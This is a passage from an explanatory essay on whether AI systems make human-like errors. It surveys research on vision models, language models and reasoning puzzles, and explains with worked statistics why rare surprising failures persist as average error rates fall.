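Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, blurred and rotated images and several kinds of noise. The models' training sets ranged from about a million pictures to 940 million. Ninety people made 85,120 judgements in a laboratory.

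The best models had caught up with or overtaken people in accuracy on most of the 17 sets, and the size of the training set made more difference than the architecture. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a wide margin overall. This is strong evidence that networks can cope with unfamiliar contexts, although hundreds of millions of training pictures probably include some of these conditions, such as grey or low-contrast images.

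The pattern of errors changed less. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, swapped surfaces and blurred images), people were still more accurate than the models, and the models that came closest in accuracy also made the most human-like errors. On sketches, a few models made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. One was CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pictures paired with text. On the other 12 sets, where models were more accurate than people, a large gap in kappa remained, and the models less affected by the distortions made errors no more like people's.

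Some of this split may come from how kappa is calculated, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that machines fail in different places from people as their error rates fall. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa can't be high when two systems differ much in accuracy. Suppose a person gets 75 of 100 pictures right and a network gets 95, and the person also misses all five pictures the network misses. Their errors overlap as much as possible, but observed agreement is 0.80, expected agreement is 0.725, and kappa is only 0.27, which is lower than the usual figure for two people. A network that outperforms people can therefore look less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes. On the five sets where people were more accurate, an improving network would move closer to human accuracy, so its highest possible kappa would rise.

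Klein and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results by repeatedly drawing random samples of the recorded answers and recomputing kappa. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. But the intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking overlapped, so we can't tell from these data which of two similarly placed models agrees more with people. With 400 pictures and a true kappa of 0.5, the interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures, at a difficulty where accuracy is around 75%. Their intervals account for chance variation but not for the limit that unequal accuracy puts on kappa, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

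Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models resemble one another because they train on similar pictures and so learn the same shortcuts. They report evidence that two identical networks trained on very different pictures share fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same pictures, as this explanation predicts. Similar training pictures would also explain why changing the architecture or removing the labels had made so little difference.

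### Distortions of equal difficulty

A blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 have no common scale, so a study that averages over distortions may mix easy pictures with hopeless ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put the distortions in order by how much they reduce people's accuracy. They first converted each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The score for a distortion is then:

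Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / standard deviation without it

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was about 2.14 (roughly 90% accuracy), with a standard deviation of about 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 50% (a logit of zero) would score about −7.6, meaning 7.6 standard deviations below that mean.

The scores fell into four groups, from those for undistorted or nearly undistorted pictures to those for pictures on which people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left the last group out, because people who are guessing don't agree with one another either. They compared 31 models with people on mild and severe distortions separately. To measure agreement, they averaged kappa and how often two systems give the same wrong label when both are wrong. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

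Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like. Vision transformers were the least human-like family on mild distortions, even though they were often more accurate. On severe distortions, convolutional networks were further from people than vision transformers were, and with heavy blur or noise their kappa with people was close to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

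The last two results and CLIP's strong showing agree with the 2020 and 2021 studies. The importance of architecture is harder to reconcile with them. The earlier papers describe networks that make much the same errors whatever their design, while Xu and colleagues found that each family's resemblance to people varies across the distortions in its own way. Both can be true, since networks may share most of their errors and still differ in how a particular kind of blur affects them. Combining results from mild and severe distortions would also tend to hide a difference that reverses between them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training may account for some of what they attribute to architecture, and the models that learned from text had also seen far more pictures.

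Their result is not independent confirmation, because they reused human answers from the 2021 study, which had about four people for each condition. Nearly all the evidence in this section so far comes from one laboratory in Tübingen and one task, naming an object at a glance.

When a person and a model both got a mildly distorted picture wrong, however, several models chose the same wrong label as the person nearly as often as another person would have. Xu and colleagues describe such pictures as containing "false leads". A distortion can make a bear look like a dog to both people and machines, even if they disagree about which pictures are difficult.

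### Shared errors among language models

Language models allow a stricter comparison, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. For 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the average was 60%. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

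Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, a typical increase in one model's accuracy was associated with a larger rise in agreement than having the same developer was. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the reverse was true. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Goel and colleagues, using a different measure in the same year, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

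Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, however, because question writers include tempting wrong answers. People would cluster on those too. If the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which would make accurate models appear to share more errors. Kim and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so their results show that models err together, but not that they do so more than people.

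*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. For comparison, it cites earlier research on human forecasters, which typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. But those people answered different questions, and the choice of questions affects the correlation, because an event that nobody expected pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. The study also covers only three models, all well behind the current ones.

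If errors overlap this much, asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade the answers of others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. They also simulated up to 20 firms recruiting for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model can't count on the next to correct the mistake.

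Agreement among models is also useful, because when many models share an error, a developer can look for it in advance by testing other models, even if a person would never think of it.

### Are these comparisons fair to machines?

The psychologist Chaz Firestone raised a general objection in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Performance is what a system does on a particular test, and competence is what it is able to do. Someone who knows the answer but presses the wrong key has the competence without the performance. We allow for such slips when we judge people, and perhaps we should do the same for a network if the test was awkward for it for reasons unrelated to seeing.

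In the picture experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patterned image that interrupted further processing. Geirhos and colleagues chose this limit because most of the networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas a person who keeps looking can reconsider. People might well have done better with more time, so the limit favoured the networks. But people also had an advantage, because they have seen sketches, silhouettes and fog all their lives, while a network trained on ImageNet has learned mostly from ordinary photographs.

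The larger training sets provide a partial test of that second complaint. If lack of experience explained the whole difference, giving networks far more pictures should have made their errors like people's. It closed most of the gap in accuracy but only part of the gap in which pictures they get wrong. This is evidence that networks and people use different methods, though it is weaker than it first appears because kappa depends on accuracy.

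Another objection is that people make strange visual errors too, such as falling for optical illusions. But an illusion that works on nearly everyone raises the agreement between people, so illusions do not count against the finding. Evidence that people and machines fall for the same things would count against it, and Elsayed and colleagues reported some in 2018. They worked with adversarial inputs, which are inputs that somebody has searched for or built to make a system fail. Small changes to photographs, designed to mislead image classifiers, also made people more likely to misidentify the pictures when they saw them very briefly.

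People and networks must therefore share some sensitivities, as the false leads in the study by Xu and colleagues also suggest. The experiment doesn't show that they are equally vulnerable, because the people saw the pictures only briefly. A person who is unsure can look again, whereas an ordinary image classifier given the same altered picture again repeats the same calculation and makes the same mistake.

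### Human-like mistakes in everyday reasoning

The best evidence for similar errors comes from language. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to say warmer. The share of people who answered correctly was 79% when the soup was replaced with coffee, but less than 1% when it was replaced with stew.

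This is much like the car-wash question, and here people fall for the misleading detail at least as badly. People averaged 71% over the whole test. Inattention doesn't explain their errors, because in a second group, people who had missed a question were much more likely to miss it again later, and some defended the wrong answer. They may partly have been following the sensible conversational rule that nobody mentions a stove unless it matters. A model trained on human writing could easily pick up the same rule.

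Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, matched people best. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its results correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89. This is a looser kind of agreement than kappa because it compares averages over groups of questions. On another set of questions that differed only in details such as the food, the correlation for single questions was 0.40. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) reports a similarly broad resemblance in models that handle both text and images. Their accuracy on verbal reasoning falls as the questions get harder for people.

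Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the source of the resemblance. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, responded mainly to incidental content, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain. Others responded mainly to the relation that determined the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads reduced the match with people much more than switching off the relation heads. So in these models, the human-like answers depend on sensitivity to surface detail, which critics often cite as proof that language models don't reason. The experiment can't show that the same mechanism operates in people.

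How this resemblance changes as models improve is less clear. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% on the everyday questions, well above people, and matched people's answers less closely than Gemma did. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) seems to report the opposite. It tested models on logic problems for which a psychological theory predicts people's mistakes. In models that users rated more highly, a larger share of the errors matched those predictions.

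The two results measure different things, so they need not conflict. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors on a test, 30 of them typical of people, and a newer model makes 20, 10 of them typical of people. The human-like share of errors has risen from 30% to 50%. But the newer model also correctly answers 20 questions where the older one made a typically human mistake, so its answers as a whole may match people's less well. Users would also see fewer errors that aren't typical of people, 10 instead of 70.

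## Why does a lower error rate not remove surprising failures?

A newer model that makes 10 unhuman errors instead of 70 has improved on the kind of error that surprises people. Its total error rate could have fallen a long way without that. Suppose that 1% of the cases a system receives are unfamiliar, and that it gets 40% of those wrong and 5% of the familiar ones. Its developers then cut the error rate on familiar cases to 0.5%, and nothing changes on the unfamiliar ones. For every 100,000 cases:

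| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 99,000 familiar cases | 4,950 | 495 |
| Errors on 1,000 unfamiliar cases | 400 | 400 |
| Total error rate | 5.35% | 0.895% |
| Unfamiliar cases as a share of all errors | 7% | 45% |

The total error rate has fallen to a sixth of what it was, but the system is no more reliable on unfamiliar cases. These cases used to account for about one error in 13 and now account for almost one in two. Users may therefore feel that the system's mistakes have become stranger, although it makes no more strange mistakes than before.

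This assumes that the error rate on unfamiliar cases stays at 40%. If it also fell tenfold, to 4%, the total error rate would drop to 0.535% and unfamiliar cases would still account for 7% of errors. Much of the disagreement about whether surprising errors will persist is about how the error rate on unfamiliar cases changes as systems improve, and only measurements can settle that.

### What a clean test record can establish

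If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent test cases all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher error rate, the chance of at least one failure is above 95%. A thousand correct answers in a row therefore support the claim that the error rate is below 0.3%. To support a claim that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million correct answers in a row.

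The same record supports much weaker conclusions about rare kinds of case. A test of 3,000 cases in which 1% are unfamiliar contains about 30 unfamiliar ones. If the system makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.1% for all cases but about 10% for the unfamiliar ones. A kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the test.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test cases came from. A driverless car's perfect record on dry roads gives no bound for driving in snow. And the cases have to be independent, so a developer may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from the question itself.

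Even when the error rate falls, the number of errors can rise if the system is used more. If use of the system in the table grows from one million cases to 20 million while it improves, its total errors increase from 53,500 to 179,000, and its errors on unfamiliar cases increase from 4,000 to 80,000. People hear about individual failures, so they can hear about more of them each year even as the system improves. Records of real deployments are hard to interpret unless they give both the number of failures and the amount of use.

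Wider use can also change the mix of cases. If new customers raise the unfamiliar share from 1% to 3%, the improved system's error rate rises from 0.895% to 1.685% with no change to the system. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) writes that, in general, an organisation does worse than a public benchmark would suggest exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst. He recommends that providers report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can reweight the scores for its own work.

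### How close the nearest error is

An error can be extremely rare and still be very close to an ordinary input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked out how close for image classifiers. A picture with n pixel values is a point in a space with n dimensions, and the points that the network misclassifies form a region of that space. Now add Gaussian noise to the picture, which means shifting every pixel value by an independent random amount, usually of about size σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy versions that the network gets wrong. If μ is below one half, a theorem of geometry gives:

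median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share μ of the curve to its left. It is negative for small μ, so the bound is positive. It grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate in noise | Bound on the median distance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ |

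Making the network 10,000 times more reliable in noise only about doubles the bound. The noise moves a picture about σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. That is about 55σ for pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. Even when the network makes only one error in a million, half of the noisy pictures are less than a tenth of that distance from an error.

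In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre. The noisy versions of a picture lie close to such a sphere, with the original picture at its centre. If the network misclassifies 1% of them, it must also misclassify some images much closer to the original.

The theorem assumes nothing about how the network works, but it does assume that the noise is Gaussian and that the noisy picture has the same correct label as the original. It also measures the distance to errors from the noisy picture. Estimating their distance from the original photograph requires assuming that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat. Ford and colleagues tested this on several networks and found the nearest errors at about the distances expected for a flat boundary.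 The exception was a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to handwritten digits. It did resist them, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise was only 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network.

The result explains why adversarial inputs can remain after large improvements in accuracy. Someone who searches for a nearby error will usually still find one. The result is much less relevant to ordinary users, because at an error rate of one in a million, random noise almost never produces a mistake, however close the mistakes are.

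Ford and colleagues also came across failures without searching for them. One network was 57% accurate on pictures with severe noise, but only 10% accurate on the same pictures after ordinary JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see. They note that another network's accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test was in some sense "superhuman", yet it still made many mistakes on that test that a person never would.

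### A model of uneven reliability

Noise is only one way for a case to differ from the training examples. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), tasks are points on a line, and similar tasks are close together. The correct answer wanders randomly along the line, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are. The system knows the right answer at some randomly scattered points and makes the best possible guess in between. For a task at x, between known points at a and b, its expected squared error is:

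v(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the length of the gap.

Users end up in long gaps more often than one might expect. Gans compares the system to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If points are scattered randomly at a density of λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The average error that users experience is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what we would calculate from a gap of average length.

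Gans treats scaling up a system as adding known points. This never increases the error on any task and reduces the average error in proportion, but the relative unevenness stays the same. If the spans of the bridge shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, people still spend 80% of their time on the long ones. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

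People usually care whether an error exceeds some fixed amount, rather than how large it is relative to the system's typical error. Suppose a user can tolerate an expected squared error equal to the system's current average. Gans's formulas imply that about 38% of tasks exceed this limit. If the density of known points rises tenfold and the limit stays the same, fewer than one task in 100,000 exceeds it. In this model, scale therefore almost eliminates failures of any given size, but it doesn't change how much worse the worst tasks are than the typical one. Gans notes that in practice coverage varies from one region to another, which could leave some regions hard even for a very large system. That would be a better reason to expect persistent failures, but it is an addition to the basic model, which has no supporting data and simplifies tasks to a single dimension.

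The model better supports the idea that users benefit from knowing where the gaps are. If they can't see the gaps, they have to rely on the system for everything or for nothing, and should refuse it if the average error is too high. Seeing the gaps lets them benefit from even a poor system by using it only near the known points. People routinely make this kind of choice with other tools, but *How can we tell good AI from bad?* in The Straits Times quotes Gans as saying that "with AI, we don't know which is which".

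### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a low error rate elsewhere cannot help with errors about arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. A language model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears in many places, but a stranger's may appear only once, in an obituary, and no other fact in the training data would help anyone work it out.

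The proof builds on a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If you draw facts at random, the share of your sample that has come up exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. A training set with many facts that appear once is therefore likely to lack many others. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

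N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly the mismatch between how much probability the model gives to its more likely responses and how often those responses occur in the data. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. With 100 million examples and an s of 20%, the second and third terms are about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ.

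The usual training objective pushes δ towards zero, so a model that has just finished learning to predict text should make errors at about this rate. Developers can then avoid the errors by training the model to answer "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, are inevitable only before that later training. They think the errors persist because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer and gain one for a right answer.

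The bound does not cover tasks that follow a rule, such as arithmetic, because it assumes that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help you answer another. Someone who has learned to add can add numbers they have never seen. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, draws the same distinction between arbitrary facts and facts that people can determine systematically.

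For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure mainly to a poor model. They treat questions that differ from the training data as a separate cause of errors, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The car-wash question is another such question. The theorem gives no reason to think that errors of this kind must continue.

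Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that once a model produces statements from outside its training data, more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination. Their proof assumes that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't cover a model that has learned a rule separating true new statements from false ones.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

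An error can also be surprising because the same system got the same question right a moment earlier. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has high bias, and one whose answers are scattered over the options has high variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and safety questions.

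Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, which could have explained the result. So the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong.

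Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Separately, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

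Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance fall. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%, even though variance has halved. The findings therefore don't imply that larger models behave more erratically overall, but they do suggest that a larger model's earlier successes on a hard task may be a poor guide to when it will fail on that task.

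Random errors are in some ways easier to deal with, because averaging several attempts reduces them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. But nobody can average 32 attempts at deleting a file or sending a payment. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that a model makes every time, like the car-wash answer in Jo's study. The models Hägele and colleagues tested are well behind current ones, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

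### Why people might check less

People also have less reason to check answers when errors are rarer. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and always reveals an error, and an undetected error wastes an hour. At an error rate of 5.35%, checking saves an average of 3.2 minutes per answer, so it is worth the minute. At 0.895%, it saves about half a minute, which is less than the check takes, so a sensible person stops checking. That person caught every error before the improvement but now misses all of them, and nearly half of those are on unfamiliar cases.

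Stopping is the right decision if every error loses an hour, but it is a mistake if the unfamiliar errors do much more harm, and someone who has mostly seen familiar cases may not know that they do. The Straits Times column similarly says that hidden security flaws and faulty engineering calculations remain a problem even if they are rare and the average quality is excellent. It adds that harder tasks are often harder to check, so the problem may grow as the systems become more capable.

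This argument is about incentives, and measuring how strongly people respond to them would require an experiment that varies the error rate. The consultants who worked with GPT-4 tended to rely on it too much, which fits the argument. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not vary how often the model was wrong, so their study can't show that people relied on it because errors were rare.

### Accuracy usually rises on unfamiliar data too

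The best reason to doubt that unfamiliar cases stay at a 40% error rate comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained many image models on one distribution and tested each of them twice, on new pictures from that distribution and on pictures from a different one. In all, they evaluated more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the function in the noise bound, and plotted one against the other. On many pairs of data sets the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 means a perfect fit:

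| How the second set of pictures differed | R² |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

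For CIFAR-10, accuracy on the second set was usually lower than ordinary accuracy, but it rose reliably with it. Changing the size of a model, how long it trained or how much of the training set it used changed both accuracies but not the relation between them. Researchers have looked for similar relations in language models by comparing a model's loss on one collection of text with its loss on another.

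Suppose the unfamiliar cases in the example at the start of this section follow such a line, with a slope of 1. That slope is arbitrary, since real slopes vary. When accuracy on familiar cases rises from 95% to 99.5%, Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy rises by 0.93. The value for unfamiliar cases rises by the same amount, which takes their accuracy from 60% to about 88%. Out of 100,000 cases, errors on unfamiliar ones fall from 400 to about 118. But these surprising errors still grow from 7% to 19% of all errors, because errors on familiar cases fall even faster.

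Miller and colleagues' result is strong evidence that models with better average accuracy also do better on unfamiliar cases. But accuracy on the second set is also an average, so it can hide a rare kind of case on which every model fails. The line also doesn't mean that models cope with change as well as people do. People score about the same on CIFAR-10 and on new photographs collected to match it, while the models Miller and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on the new photographs.

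Their mathematical explanation for the line also assumes that the change in the data does not depend on the models being tested. If an adversary chooses the change after studying the models, the relation can disappear. Something similar may happen without an adversary, since a question like the car-wash one spreads online because models get it wrong.

### Where the relation breaks down

For some changes in the data, ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on the changed data. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a linear fit between the two accuracies had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they used noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere can therefore depend on details of the change that most people might not think to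 check.

Higher accuracy on ordinary data can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the right label. They also gave each image a wrong label with probability one half. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted images. A network can only fit a wrong label by relying on incidental details of the picture, and relying on those details causes errors when the data change. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, adding training data raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy on shifted data.

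The reversal required wrong labels, a shortcut, and networks that fitted every wrong label. With correct labels, the usual relation held despite the shortcut. It also held, though less strongly, among networks that had not fitted every wrong label. Wrong labels are common in large data sets, but Sanyal and colleagues added far more of them than a developer would normally face.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation that resembles the example of the cows and camels, with colour in place of the background. As colour became a better guide to the label in the training data, training accuracy rose towards 99%, while accuracy fell to 14% on test data in which the link with colour was reversed. The training data changed from one comparison to the next, whereas Miller and colleagues compared models trained on the same data. The simulation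 is therefore not evidence about whether the better of two such models will also do better elsewhere.

The most worrying exception came from real differences between hospitals, not artificial changes. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect breast cancer in tissue samples, then tested them on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each kind of model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

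## What happened to odd errors as language models and driverless cars improved?

Tracking particular failures across generations of systems can also show whether improvement removes odd errors. Language models and driverless cars have both improved a great deal on ordinary measures, and their failures are well documented. But developers read about the famous failures, so a newer system may pass a well-known test and still have the weakness it exposed.

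### Alice's brothers and sisters

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models with a short family puzzle in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The researchers wrote four versions with different pairs of small numbers and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. The reasoning is the same in all four, so a model that had learned it should do about equally well on each.

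GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never got the answer right. Accuracy also varied widely with the numbers used. GPT-4 was almost always right with one pair and almost always wrong with another.

The researchers then kept the first sentence but asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. Models that had failed the original puzzle did well on this version. They could therefore do the sum and identify Alice as a girl, but they could not reliably work out which sum the original question required.

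The puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved all four versions and a copy with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a version the researchers had not yet published, which had nearly the same structure but mentioned both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data.

They couldn't inspect that data, so they tried to reproduce the pattern in a model they could train themselves. Llama 3.1 8B initially got almost every version of the puzzle wrong. After training on examples of the original, it got most versions right but still did poorly on the one with Alice and Bob. A model can therefore stop making a known error and still make closely related ones. Other repairs may fix more, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and its extra training covered only one puzzle.

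Models trained to reason at length before answering did better than earlier ones, but their scores on harder mathematics were still a poor guide to how they would do on a version about friends instead of siblings:

| Model | MATH-500 (competition problems) | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

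On three of the newer puzzles, the largest conventional models averaged well below 20% correct, while OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% and varied much less between versions of the same puzzle. Nezhurina and colleagues can't rule out that these two were trained on similar puzzles, and they acknowledge that their puzzles are not very diverse. The models in the study are much weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how a failure changes between generations of models than of how a model would perform today.

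### Were the irrelevant details really irrelevant?

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to school arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard test, into templates with replaceable names and numbers, generated 50 new sets of the questions, and evaluated 25 models. Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 79.1% on the new sets, and its best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and averaged 94.9% on the new sets, so the strongest models of 2024 already handled new numbers well.

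Adding an irrelevant detail, like the five smaller kiwis in Mitchell's example, reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. BGR's *This Apple AI Study Suggests ChatGPT And Other Chatbots Can't Actually Reason* gives a drop of 17.5% for o1-preview, although that model answered the kiwi question correctly when BGR's writer tried it.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, retests this result on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell by almost as much on these as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified the added details as truly irrelevant in only 117 of the questions. On those 117, accuracy fell by between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

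One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". A careful person might well change the total after reading that. People may make the same kind of inference when answering Studdiford and Lupyan's question about the stove. The drop nearly disappeared even for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Later progress can't explain that, so at least part of the original failure probably came from the questions.

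The filter may have removed real failures as well. Language models share many of their errors, so if GPT-5.5 wrongly classified a detail as relevant, it would have rejected the sort of question that other models get wrong. A second check by Claude Opus accepted about 36% of the details instead of 12% and also left no clear drop, but Claude Opus is a language model too and may share those errors. People would need to judge the details to establish how much of the original effect was a mistake by the models.

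### The car wash, measured more carefully

In a single attempt, 42 of 53 models answered incorrectly. Wunderlich then asked every model the question ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right only some of the time. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, was right every time.

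Some correct answers also had bad reasoning behind them. Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them causes pollution. When Wunderlich repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded that he should walk.

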